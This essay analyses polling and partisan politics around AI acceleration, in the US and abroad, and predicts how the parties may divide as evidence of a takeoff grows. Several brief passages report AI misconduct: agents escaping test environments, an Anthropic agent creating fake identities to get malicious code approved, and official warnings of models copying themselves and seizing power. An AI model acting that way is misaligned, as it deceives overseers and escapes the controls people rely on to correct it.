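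Survey results on attitudes to AI vary a lot with the wording of the question. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) compares five surveys that all recruited people at random. When the Pew Research Center offered the middle answer "equally concerned and excited", 37% chose it and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, 34% chose good. In all five surveys, though, more people were negative than positive.

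Worry about AI is a poor guide to whether people believe a takeoff has begun. Saying that AI is developing "too fast" expresses a preference about its pace, and a person can hold that preference without believing the pace has changed. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) includes an interview with a Minnesota truck driver who could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. He has reason to want AI slowed whether or not Claude writes Anthropic's code. Someone who thinks a takeoff has begun and looks forward to it might answer that the pace is about right.

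Quinnipiac's question about human survival comes closer, but people can fear for humanity without expecting AI to improve itself. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Pollsters would do better to ask whether AI companies are improving their systems faster than two years ago, and how much of any speedup is due to AI doing the research. Many people would have to guess, but pollsters could at least see whether Democrats and Republicans guess differently.

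### The party gap has reversed

Pew has asked the same question about concern and excitement over AI since 2021, though it introduced the question slightly differently that year. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By 2025 the gap had vanished, with 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans mainly concerned. In June 2026 the figures were 56% and 49%, so the gap has swung by about 22 points since 2023. Most of the change since 2025 was among Democrats.

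YouGov found a similar swing in the most extreme fear, that AI could end humanity. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this. The latest figures, in *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, are 61% and 44%. YouGov relies on a panel that anyone can join, and Roser left such polls out of his comparison because they can be badly biased. The change is probably more reliable than the percentages themselves, because the bias should be similar in both years.

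In three polls from 2026, the size of the gap depends on the question. The middle row comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| Answer | Pollster and dates | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September 18–21 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
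| More concerned than excited | Pew, June 22–28 | 56% | 49% | 7 |

The parties agree more about what government should do. Labow reports that similar shares of each party thought it highly important to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote innovation. They differed over the environment and competition with other countries, subjects that divided them long before AI. In a June and July survey reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

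Opinions of the people in charge have split along party lines more than opinions of the technology. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February, Democrats had become the party with less confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. A poll in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* found that 57% of MAGA supporters had such confidence, compared with 36% of all voters. I suspect that many of these people were judging the Trump administration more than AI. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the two parties viewed AI companies about equally in 2024, but that Democrats had since become much more hostile to them than Republicans. Even so, 35% of Democrats in the same survey said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans.

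Neither party has a clear advantage in public opinion on AI. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 51% of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% thought Republicans would, a gap within the margin of error. Rothschild (2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small edge. In the AP-NORC poll later that month, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

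### What interest groups have said about acceleration

The leaders of the frontier developers mostly agree that AI is accelerating or soon will be. Altman and Musk say the singularity has arrived, and Axios quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying humanity is in its "foothills". In September a group that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, an Anthropic co-founder and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton published a white paper about an intelligence explosion. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that the group warned a year's worth of advances could occur within weeks. They called this far from certain, since a shortage of computing power or diminishing returns could prevent it. They want governments to be able to see how far companies have automated their research, and to slow it if necessary.

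Some investors have put money into the same possibility. Axios reports that Recursive Superintelligence, a company founded by Richard Socher, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build self-improving AI. Jeff Dean left his post as Google's chief scientist to start Discovery Loop, which plans to use its automated research system first on its own AI designs. Khosla Ventures and Radical Ventures led the company's funding. Investing takes more commitment than giving an interview, but venture investors expect most of their bets to fail, so they need only think a takeoff is possible to invest.

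Chip makers mostly talk about demand. Jensen Huang, as head of Nvidia, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI's dangers and its effect on jobs. Many advocates of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also sceptical. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. A takeoff would weaken the case for open weights, because a model that could speed up dangerous research would be hard to withdraw once people had downloaded it. But LeCun's technical objections predate the present argument, so self-interest is a poor explanation for them.

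Trade unions have said much more about jobs than about AI acceleration. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, campaigns against AI-driven layoffs and surveillance, and the Teamsters want laws requiring a human driver in heavy automated trucks. Neither demand depends on whether AI research is speeding up. Unions also have differing interests, since construction unions gain from the data centres that other campaigners want to stop.

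Populist and religious conservatives have some of the strongest views. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a safety campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed it, as did Hinton and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

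National-security officials tend to treat possible acceleration as a reason to hurry. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. When asked about a pause, he said he worried that China might not pause too.

So people's views about whether AI is accelerating line up poorly with what they want done about it:

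| | Wants AI developed quickly | Wants AI slowed or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks AI is speeding up its own development, or soon could | Investors in self-improving AI, many national-security officials | Amodei, authors of the September white paper, safety campaigners, some populist conservatives |
| Doubts it, or takes no position | Chip makers, many open-weight advocates | Unions, opponents of data centres |

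Altman and Musk are hard to place, because in September both endorsed the idea of a slowdown while their companies kept racing. If the debate split cleanly into two camps, almost everyone who wanted fast development would deny the danger, and almost everyone else would affirm it.

### Divisions inside each party

Among Republicans, Trump has resisted a slowdown on the grounds that it would give China an advantage. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, argued in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid takeoff had failed, since no leading model had used its intelligence to improve itself and leave the others behind. His evidence was that the best models had similar scores, but this could also happen if the whole industry were speeding up together.

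Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a law that would have the government test advanced AI systems before release, partly to check for the risk of losing control of them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. The administration then tried to restrain those laws by executive order, over objections from Republicans including Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. Most Republican voters are closer to Hawley than to Trump on the pace of AI, as the 54% in the AP-NORC poll shows.

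Democrats are more united in their worry but differ about the remedy. Senator Chris Van Hollen wants to "pump the brakes" until there are mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, called for a national halt to new data centres, while Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, has tried to attract them. In California, Gavin Newsom vetoed a far-reaching AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a narrower one a year later.

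### Money and the midterm elections

AI companies and their investors have also funded political campaigns on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. The super PAC Leading the Future opposes what it sees as excessive regulation. (A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.) Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

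Cryptocurrency and AI groups together spent about $250 million on the midterms. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that most of the races they spent in were for safe seats, but that nearly three-quarters of the money went to competitive ones. By the morning after the vote, twelve of the competitive races had a projected winner, and the groups' side had lost nine of them. Across the twelve, the groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Because these totals include crypto money, they can't be used to judge how AI donors did on their own. The best evidence on that is Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, which reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First, which opposes the industry's campaign against regulation, called the results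 "a crushing blow" to it.

A week before the election, Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the groups were changing tactics because of a backlash from both parties. They could still claim a good record because, as White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, they went undefeated in races their candidates were always going to win.

The 2026 midterm results don't show what voters thought about AI acceleration. Democrats won control of Congress, but the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, so Republicans backed by AI money would probably have done badly without it. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that the part of AI that mattered to voters was data centres. People object to those because of electricity bills, water and land, so a voter could think AI research was stagnating and still oppose a data centre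 nearby.

### How officials reacted to METR's report

METR published its findings two days after the election. No member of Congress or senior administration official seems to have responded prominently in the next month. The best-known calls for action came from commentators, who wanted Congress to obtain the unredacted evidence.

Officials had reacted much faster to other events. After Anthropic insiders warned in September that AI could end humanity, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported alarm on Capitol Hill, including one House Democrat's call to "act with urgency". The letter from 51 House members in August came after AI agents escaped from test environments. Politicians can talk about a warning of extinction or a hacked company more easily than a 1.9-fold change in the slope of a capability index, especially when the AI company has redacted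 most of the best evidence.

The parties' silence may be due as much to timing as to the subject. Many members had just lost their seats, and the new Democratic majorities do not take over until January. The silence therefore shows little about how either party will treat the evidence, but a credible outside estimate of acceleration was not enough to make the parties take positions on it.

### Britain, the European Union and China

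People outside the United States often view AI more favorably than Americans do. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*), although worry is high in Western countries (Diego-Rosell 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Worry about work is common even where people like the technology. A Pew survey of 37 countries found pessimism about both jobs and inequality (Lippert 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Ipsos's *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* ranks Americans among the most pessimistic publics. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI products did more good than harm, though the gap is probably exaggerated because Ipsos's Chinese respondents are more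 urban and educated than the country as a whole.

Britain's main parties have largely shared a policy on advanced AI. A Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test leading models, and the Labour government that followed kept it and renamed it the AI Security Institute. The institute has published embarrassing findings about American companies' models, including that an Anthropic agent created fake identities to get malicious code approved.

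In Europe, the disagreement has been more between officials and experts than between parties. The European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act in 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which, according to its preamble, include models copying themselves or training other models. In May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, and scientists objected that she had no good evidence for this.

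China's government promotes rapid adoption of AI, and a plan from August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027. Official guidance has also acknowledged the danger of losing control, with a 2024 safety framework warning that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize power from people. In 2023 China joined the United States, Britain and the EU in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which recognized that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. None of these positions commits a government to a view on whether a takeoff has started. Because China has no competing parties, opinion there cannot divide along party lines as it does in the United States, though companies, ministries and scientists may still disagree out of public view.

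### How far sorting has gone

One way to measure partisan sorting is by how much knowing a person's party would help you guess their answer. Suppose the two parties are equally large. In the AP-NORC poll, the best guess for members of either party is "too fast", so you would be right 65% of the time whether or not you knew the party. On YouGov's question about very serious risks, knowing the party would raise the share of correct guesses from 59% to 62%. Opinion on climate change is much more sorted. In 2022 Pew found that 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans called it a major threat, so knowing the party would raise the share from about 50% to 78%.

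By this measure, partisan sorting over AI's risks is only beginning, although the reversal since 2023 has been quick. Sorting is stronger over who should be trusted to regulate AI. There is too little evidence to detect sorting over whether AI is accelerating itself. Neither party has officially affirmed or denied that it is, the interest groups fall in all four boxes of the table, and METR's report has not yet given politicians a reason to take a side.

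## What to expect politically as the evidence grows

There is still time to predict what will happen when a party takes a side on whether AI is speeding up its own development. Political scientists have tested several ways party and policy preferences change what people believe. Most of the experiments are American and concern older subjects, such as climate change and guns, but they suggest predictions about a takeoff that can be tested against later events.

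### Leaders, loyalties and unwelcome remedies

People often adopt the positions of politicians they support, which political scientists call following a party cue. This is usually hard to distinguish from shared ideology, since Republican leaders mostly hold conservative positions. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology*, separated the two by using Donald Trump, who had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues. They told some participants, for example, that he supported a minimum wage above $10 an hour (BYU News, *Does political party trump ideology*), and told a control group nothing about his views. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to adopt his position, whether it was liberal or conservative.

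Party cues probably matter less in ordinary life. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, compared 70 real news articles about political proposals with versions that had the party cues removed. Among 12,177 Americans, the cues had mostly modest effects on opinion. One likely reason is that real articles also explain the policy. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, found in two large experiments that information about a policy weakens the influence of party cues, while thinking harder does not. If the same is true of AI, party cues could be unusually powerful, because the public has little information about the pace of research inside AI companies.

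People also reason towards the answer their group prefers. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a table of results. In one version, a rash improved in 223 people who used a new skin cream and worsened in 75. Among people who did not use it, the rash improved in 107 and worsened in 21. The cream's users did worse, since 75% of them improved compared with 84% of non-users, but the raw counts make the cream look effective. Other participants saw similar tables about crime in cities that had or had not banned concealed handguns. On guns, people who were good with numbers found the right answer much more often when it suited their politics. Attempts to replicate the result have had mixed success.

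Campbell and Kay (2014) proposed in *Solution Aversion* that people also doubt a problem when they dislike the proposed remedy. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes an experiment in which participants read that global temperatures would rise 3.2 degrees this century, and then read about a remedy. Among Republicans, 22% accepted that temperatures would rise at least that much when the remedy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, compared with 55% when it was free-market innovation in green technology. The remedy made no difference to Democrats. But in an experiment about crime, people who favoured gun control played down the frequency of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

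These are large effects from small samples of 120 to 188 participants per experiment. If 60 Republicans took part in the climate experiment, the margin of error on that 33-point difference would be about 23 points either way. Much larger studies of climate messages have found much smaller effects. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), including Campbell and Kay, tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*. Six messages shifted several attitudes, but only by 1 to 4 points, and the effects varied little by party.

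The experiments closest to the case of AI are in *Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025). In four experiments, issues that had not divided liberals from conservatives began to do so once the researchers paired them with a liberal or conservative remedy. People who disliked the remedy thought the problem less serious, and people who liked it thought the problem more serious. However, the researchers measured how much people thought an issue mattered, and someone can think a takeoff unimportant without denying that it is happening.

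### Evidence still persuades people

Loyalty to a party leader does not seem to stop people from being persuaded by arguments and evidence. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, showed Americans arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, sometimes adding that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's view often moved people more than the argument did, but it did not make the argument less persuasive. As Rand explains in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, people treated the two as separate pieces of evidence and combined them. Arguments also rarely push doubters the other way. Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025), in *Reply to Loh and Ren*, found no significant backfire in their tests of ways to encourage climate action, at any level of ideology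 or belief.

When people reject good evidence, it is hard to know why, as James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019). Someone who dismisses a climate report may be protecting a political identity, or may want the truth and think climate scientists are unreliable. Most experiments can't distinguish these motives, because they record what people believe afterwards and not what they were trying to do. The difference matters because a more trusted messenger should persuade the honest doubter but may do little to persuade someone protecting an identity. With AI, honest distrust is easy to understand, because the companies that hold the evidence have so much money at stake.

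If a poll finds the parties divided over a takeoff, part of the division may come from people giving answers that favor their party rather than answers they believe. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock and colleagues found that paying Americans small sums for correct answers to factual questions about politics shrank the gap between Democrats and Republicans by more than half.

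### Climate change

Political parties that once agreed can come to disagree even as the evidence gets stronger. In 1997 about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about two fifths of Republicans. Over roughly the same period, the UN's climate panel went from reporting a "discernible" human influence on the climate to calling human emissions very likely the main cause of recent warming.

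American opinion on climate change split when politicians took up the issue. In the autumn of 1997, Bill Clinton's administration campaigned for the treaty that became the Kyoto Protocol. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the campaign and found that strong Democrats moved towards the administration's view and strong Republicans moved away from it, which left average opinion almost unchanged. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) found a similar pattern over a much longer period. They combined nearly 200 polls with an automated analysis of news coverage and concluded that Republicans had become more sceptical largely in reaction to statements by Democratic politicians. An experiment with 3,000 Americans provided further evidence for this. Other research, including *From reflexivity to anti-reflexivity*, puts more weight on the conservative politicians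 and fossil fuel companies that benefited from doubt. Both explanations could be right, because doubt that an industry pays for spreads more easily among people who already distrust the politicians on the other side.

Most people will know AI acceleration only through charts, as with climate change, and the best-known remedies for both involve regulation. But about 97% of climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, while AI experts are divided over whether a takeoff has begun. Advocates therefore cannot appeal to scientific consensus, the kind of message that did most to change climate beliefs according to *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026). Anyone can download temperature records that several independent groups maintain, but very few outsiders can check the evidence from inside AI companies.

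Oil companies stood to lose if the public believed the evidence on climate change. AI companies have reasons both to exaggerate acceleration and to play it down, so they are less likely than oil companies were to fund decades of denial.

### COVID-19 in early 2020

Opinion about climate change took a decade to split, but opinion about COVID-19 split within weeks, and COVID-19 may be the better guide to how fast a debate about a takeoff would move. Outrage Overload's *A Surprising Kind of Polarization We Don't Talk About* summarizes Kafka and Campbell's account that Americans broadly agreed about the virus until mask mandates and shutdowns appeared.

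Polls by the Pew Research Center only partly support this:

| 2020 | Democrats who saw a major threat to public health | Republicans who did | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 10–16 | 59% | 33% | 26 |
| March 19–24 | 78% | 52% | 26 |
| July | 85% | 46% | 39 |

California issued the first statewide stay-at-home order on March 19, so dislike of such orders can hardly explain the gap in the first row. That dislike may help explain why the gap was wider by July.

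The change between the first two polls is more encouraging. Each party's figure rose by 19 points in just over a week, as cases multiplied. Evidence was probably not the only cause, because Trump's tone also changed. On March 16 he asked Americans to stay at home where they could for 15 days, so some Republicans may have been following him.

In a study of about 13,000 people in seven countries, Flores, Cole and colleagues (2022) found that participants supported the same pandemic policy more when politicians on their own side proposed it. Participants also trusted nonpartisan experts, which suggests that the choice of messenger can reduce division as well as cause it.

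In an AI takeoff, as in the pandemic, the quantity that matters could grow quickly, and officials may have to act before the evidence is clear. But during the pandemic, hospitals and health departments all over the country counted cases, so a doubter in Ohio could compare a claim from New York with what was happening nearby. With AI, a doubter has METR's judgement about one company, and that company redacted most of the best evidence for the judgement.

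### Predictions and ways they could fail

People will probably be quickest to accept evidence of a takeoff when it supports a policy they already want. Safety campaigners will quote the next finding like METR's, as will officials who want to race China, while opponents of regulation will dwell on its error bars. For now this split won't follow party lines, because the proposed remedies include both slowing down and speeding up. Pollsters could test the prediction by describing a twofold speed-up to everyone, then telling half that the remedy is mandatory outside evaluators and the other half that it is building American AI faster. If both halves accept the evidence equally, the prediction is wrong. Given the results of the larger climate studies, a gap in acceptance of 5 to 10 points among Republicans is more plausible than another of 33.

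Who reports the evidence will also affect people's reactions more than the figures do. In March 2026, *Polling as Propaganda*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, dismissed a survey on AI as Democratic messaging, partly because the survey's last slide identified the rhetoric that most increased support for Democrats. That slide is a fair reason for caution, but it does not show which of the survey's numbers were wrong. People will dismiss reports of acceleration in the same way. An experiment could test this by attributing the same finding to Anthropic, METR, Trump or a senior Democrat, and separately varying the reported speed-up between 1.3x and 3x. The prediction is wrong if changing the number affects people's views more than changing the source does.

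If one party's leaders make the takeoff their issue, the other party's voters will become more doubtful. In *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship*, Coppock (2025) reanalysed a set of experiments and found that a party's endorsement of a policy raises support among its own supporters and lowers it among its opponents. The first test could come soon, because Democrats will run the congressional committees from January and may hold hearings on METR's report. If they do, belief in a takeoff should rise among Democrats and rise much less, or fall, among Republicans. If Trump announced a takeoff first, Democrats should be the doubters. The prediction is wrong if belief changes by about the same amount in both parties after one-sided hearings.

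Redacted evidence will probably make both sides harder to persuade, because each can assume that the missing parts support its view. Contrary evidence rarely makes people believe their original view more strongly, so most will keep their current positions rather than move further apart. If Congress obtains METR's unredacted report, this explanation can be tested. Doubters who now complain about redactions should become more confident in the findings if members of their own party have read the report and vouch for it. If they raise new objections instead, the redactions were not what held them back.

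Visible job losses and accidents will change opinion more than research metrics will. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* reports that people resist a leader's uncharacteristic position on issues that matter to them personally, and a lost job matters far more to most people than a capabilities index. But these events will spread worry more than accurate beliefs, since companies can lay people off because of AI even when no takeoff is under way. The first prediction is wrong if the next METR report shifts either worry or belief in a takeoff as much as a serious accident does.

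Finally, Americans will divide more than Britons. *Polarization over the Priority of Political Problems* (Blumenau and Lauderdale, 2025) found that liberal and conservative Americans disagree little about how bad each instance of a problem is, but a lot about how severe the problem is for society as a whole. It found no such pattern in Britain. Disputes over a takeoff are also largely about extent, since they concern how much AI is speeding up research. Britain's main parties also already share much of their policy on advanced AI. If the gap between Labour and Conservative voters grows as large as the American one, something about AI divides people regardless of their country's politics.

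### The case that AI will not divide the parties

These predictions all draw on issues that did divide people, which may make division look more likely than it is. AI has not yet become such an issue. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They found widespread pessimism about jobs and substantial demand for government intervention, but no strong polarization. They also found that politicizing AI made people harder to mobilize, so politicians who want action on it have a reason to keep it out of party politics.

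Leaders are also divided within their parties, so voters cannot easily follow a party line. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes two failed attempts by Republican leaders to add a ban on state AI laws to must-pass bills.

Climate change shows that agreement between the parties can disappear. In 2008 the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, supported a cap on carbon emissions, and within a few years almost no national Republican figure did. State politics suggests how AI could go the same way. For *How new issues become polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states and studied AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They explain that legislators could compromise early on because neither party owned the issue and both deferred to nonpartisan experts. Compromise became harder as AI got tied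 to subjects on which the parties already had positions, as lobbyists coordinated, and as proposals moved from mild measures to stricter ones.

Battiston and colleagues also found that people know little about AI. That weakens the case for lasting agreement, because uninformed people were among the most likely to follow Trump in either direction. AI may have stayed out of party politics mainly because few voters were paying attention, and more evidence of a takeoff would draw their attention.

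The political parties will probably disagree about what to do and whom to trust before they disagree about the facts. A factual divide as wide as the one over climate change seems less likely, because no large industry has a steady interest in denying that AI is accelerating.

### Observations that would decide it

| What to watch | Suggests the parties are dividing | Suggests they are not |
|---|---|---|
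| A repeated poll question on whether AI is speeding up its own development, through 2028 | A gap of 25 points or more | A gap under 10 points |
| Forecasts of the next measured speed-up, with prizes for accuracy | Democrats and Republicans still give different numbers | The gap mostly disappears |
| The weeks after a serious AI accident | One party's worry rises much more than the other's | Both rise by similar amounts, as in late March 2020 |
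| A vote in Congress on compulsory outside evaluators | Nearly all of one party votes against | At least a quarter of each party votes in favour |
| Politicians who disagree with their party's leaders on AI | They change sides or lose primaries | They stay prominent in both parties |

The thresholds are arbitrary, but if opinion were evenly split overall, a 25-point gap between the parties would mean that knowing someone's party let you guess their opinion correctly 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. Unless pollsters start asking the question before a party leader takes a side, nobody will be able to tell whether the leader caused the gap.

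*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a registered study that ran from August 21 to November 1, may give an early hint of how partisan the reaction to a takeoff will be. It randomly assigned people to think about AI through different parts of their identity, including their economic position, and then had them divide $100 among four organizations that deal with different consequences of AI. If thinking about their economic position brings Democrats and Republicans closer together, a takeoff that voters first notice through lost jobs would be less likely to split them by party than one they first hear about from a president.
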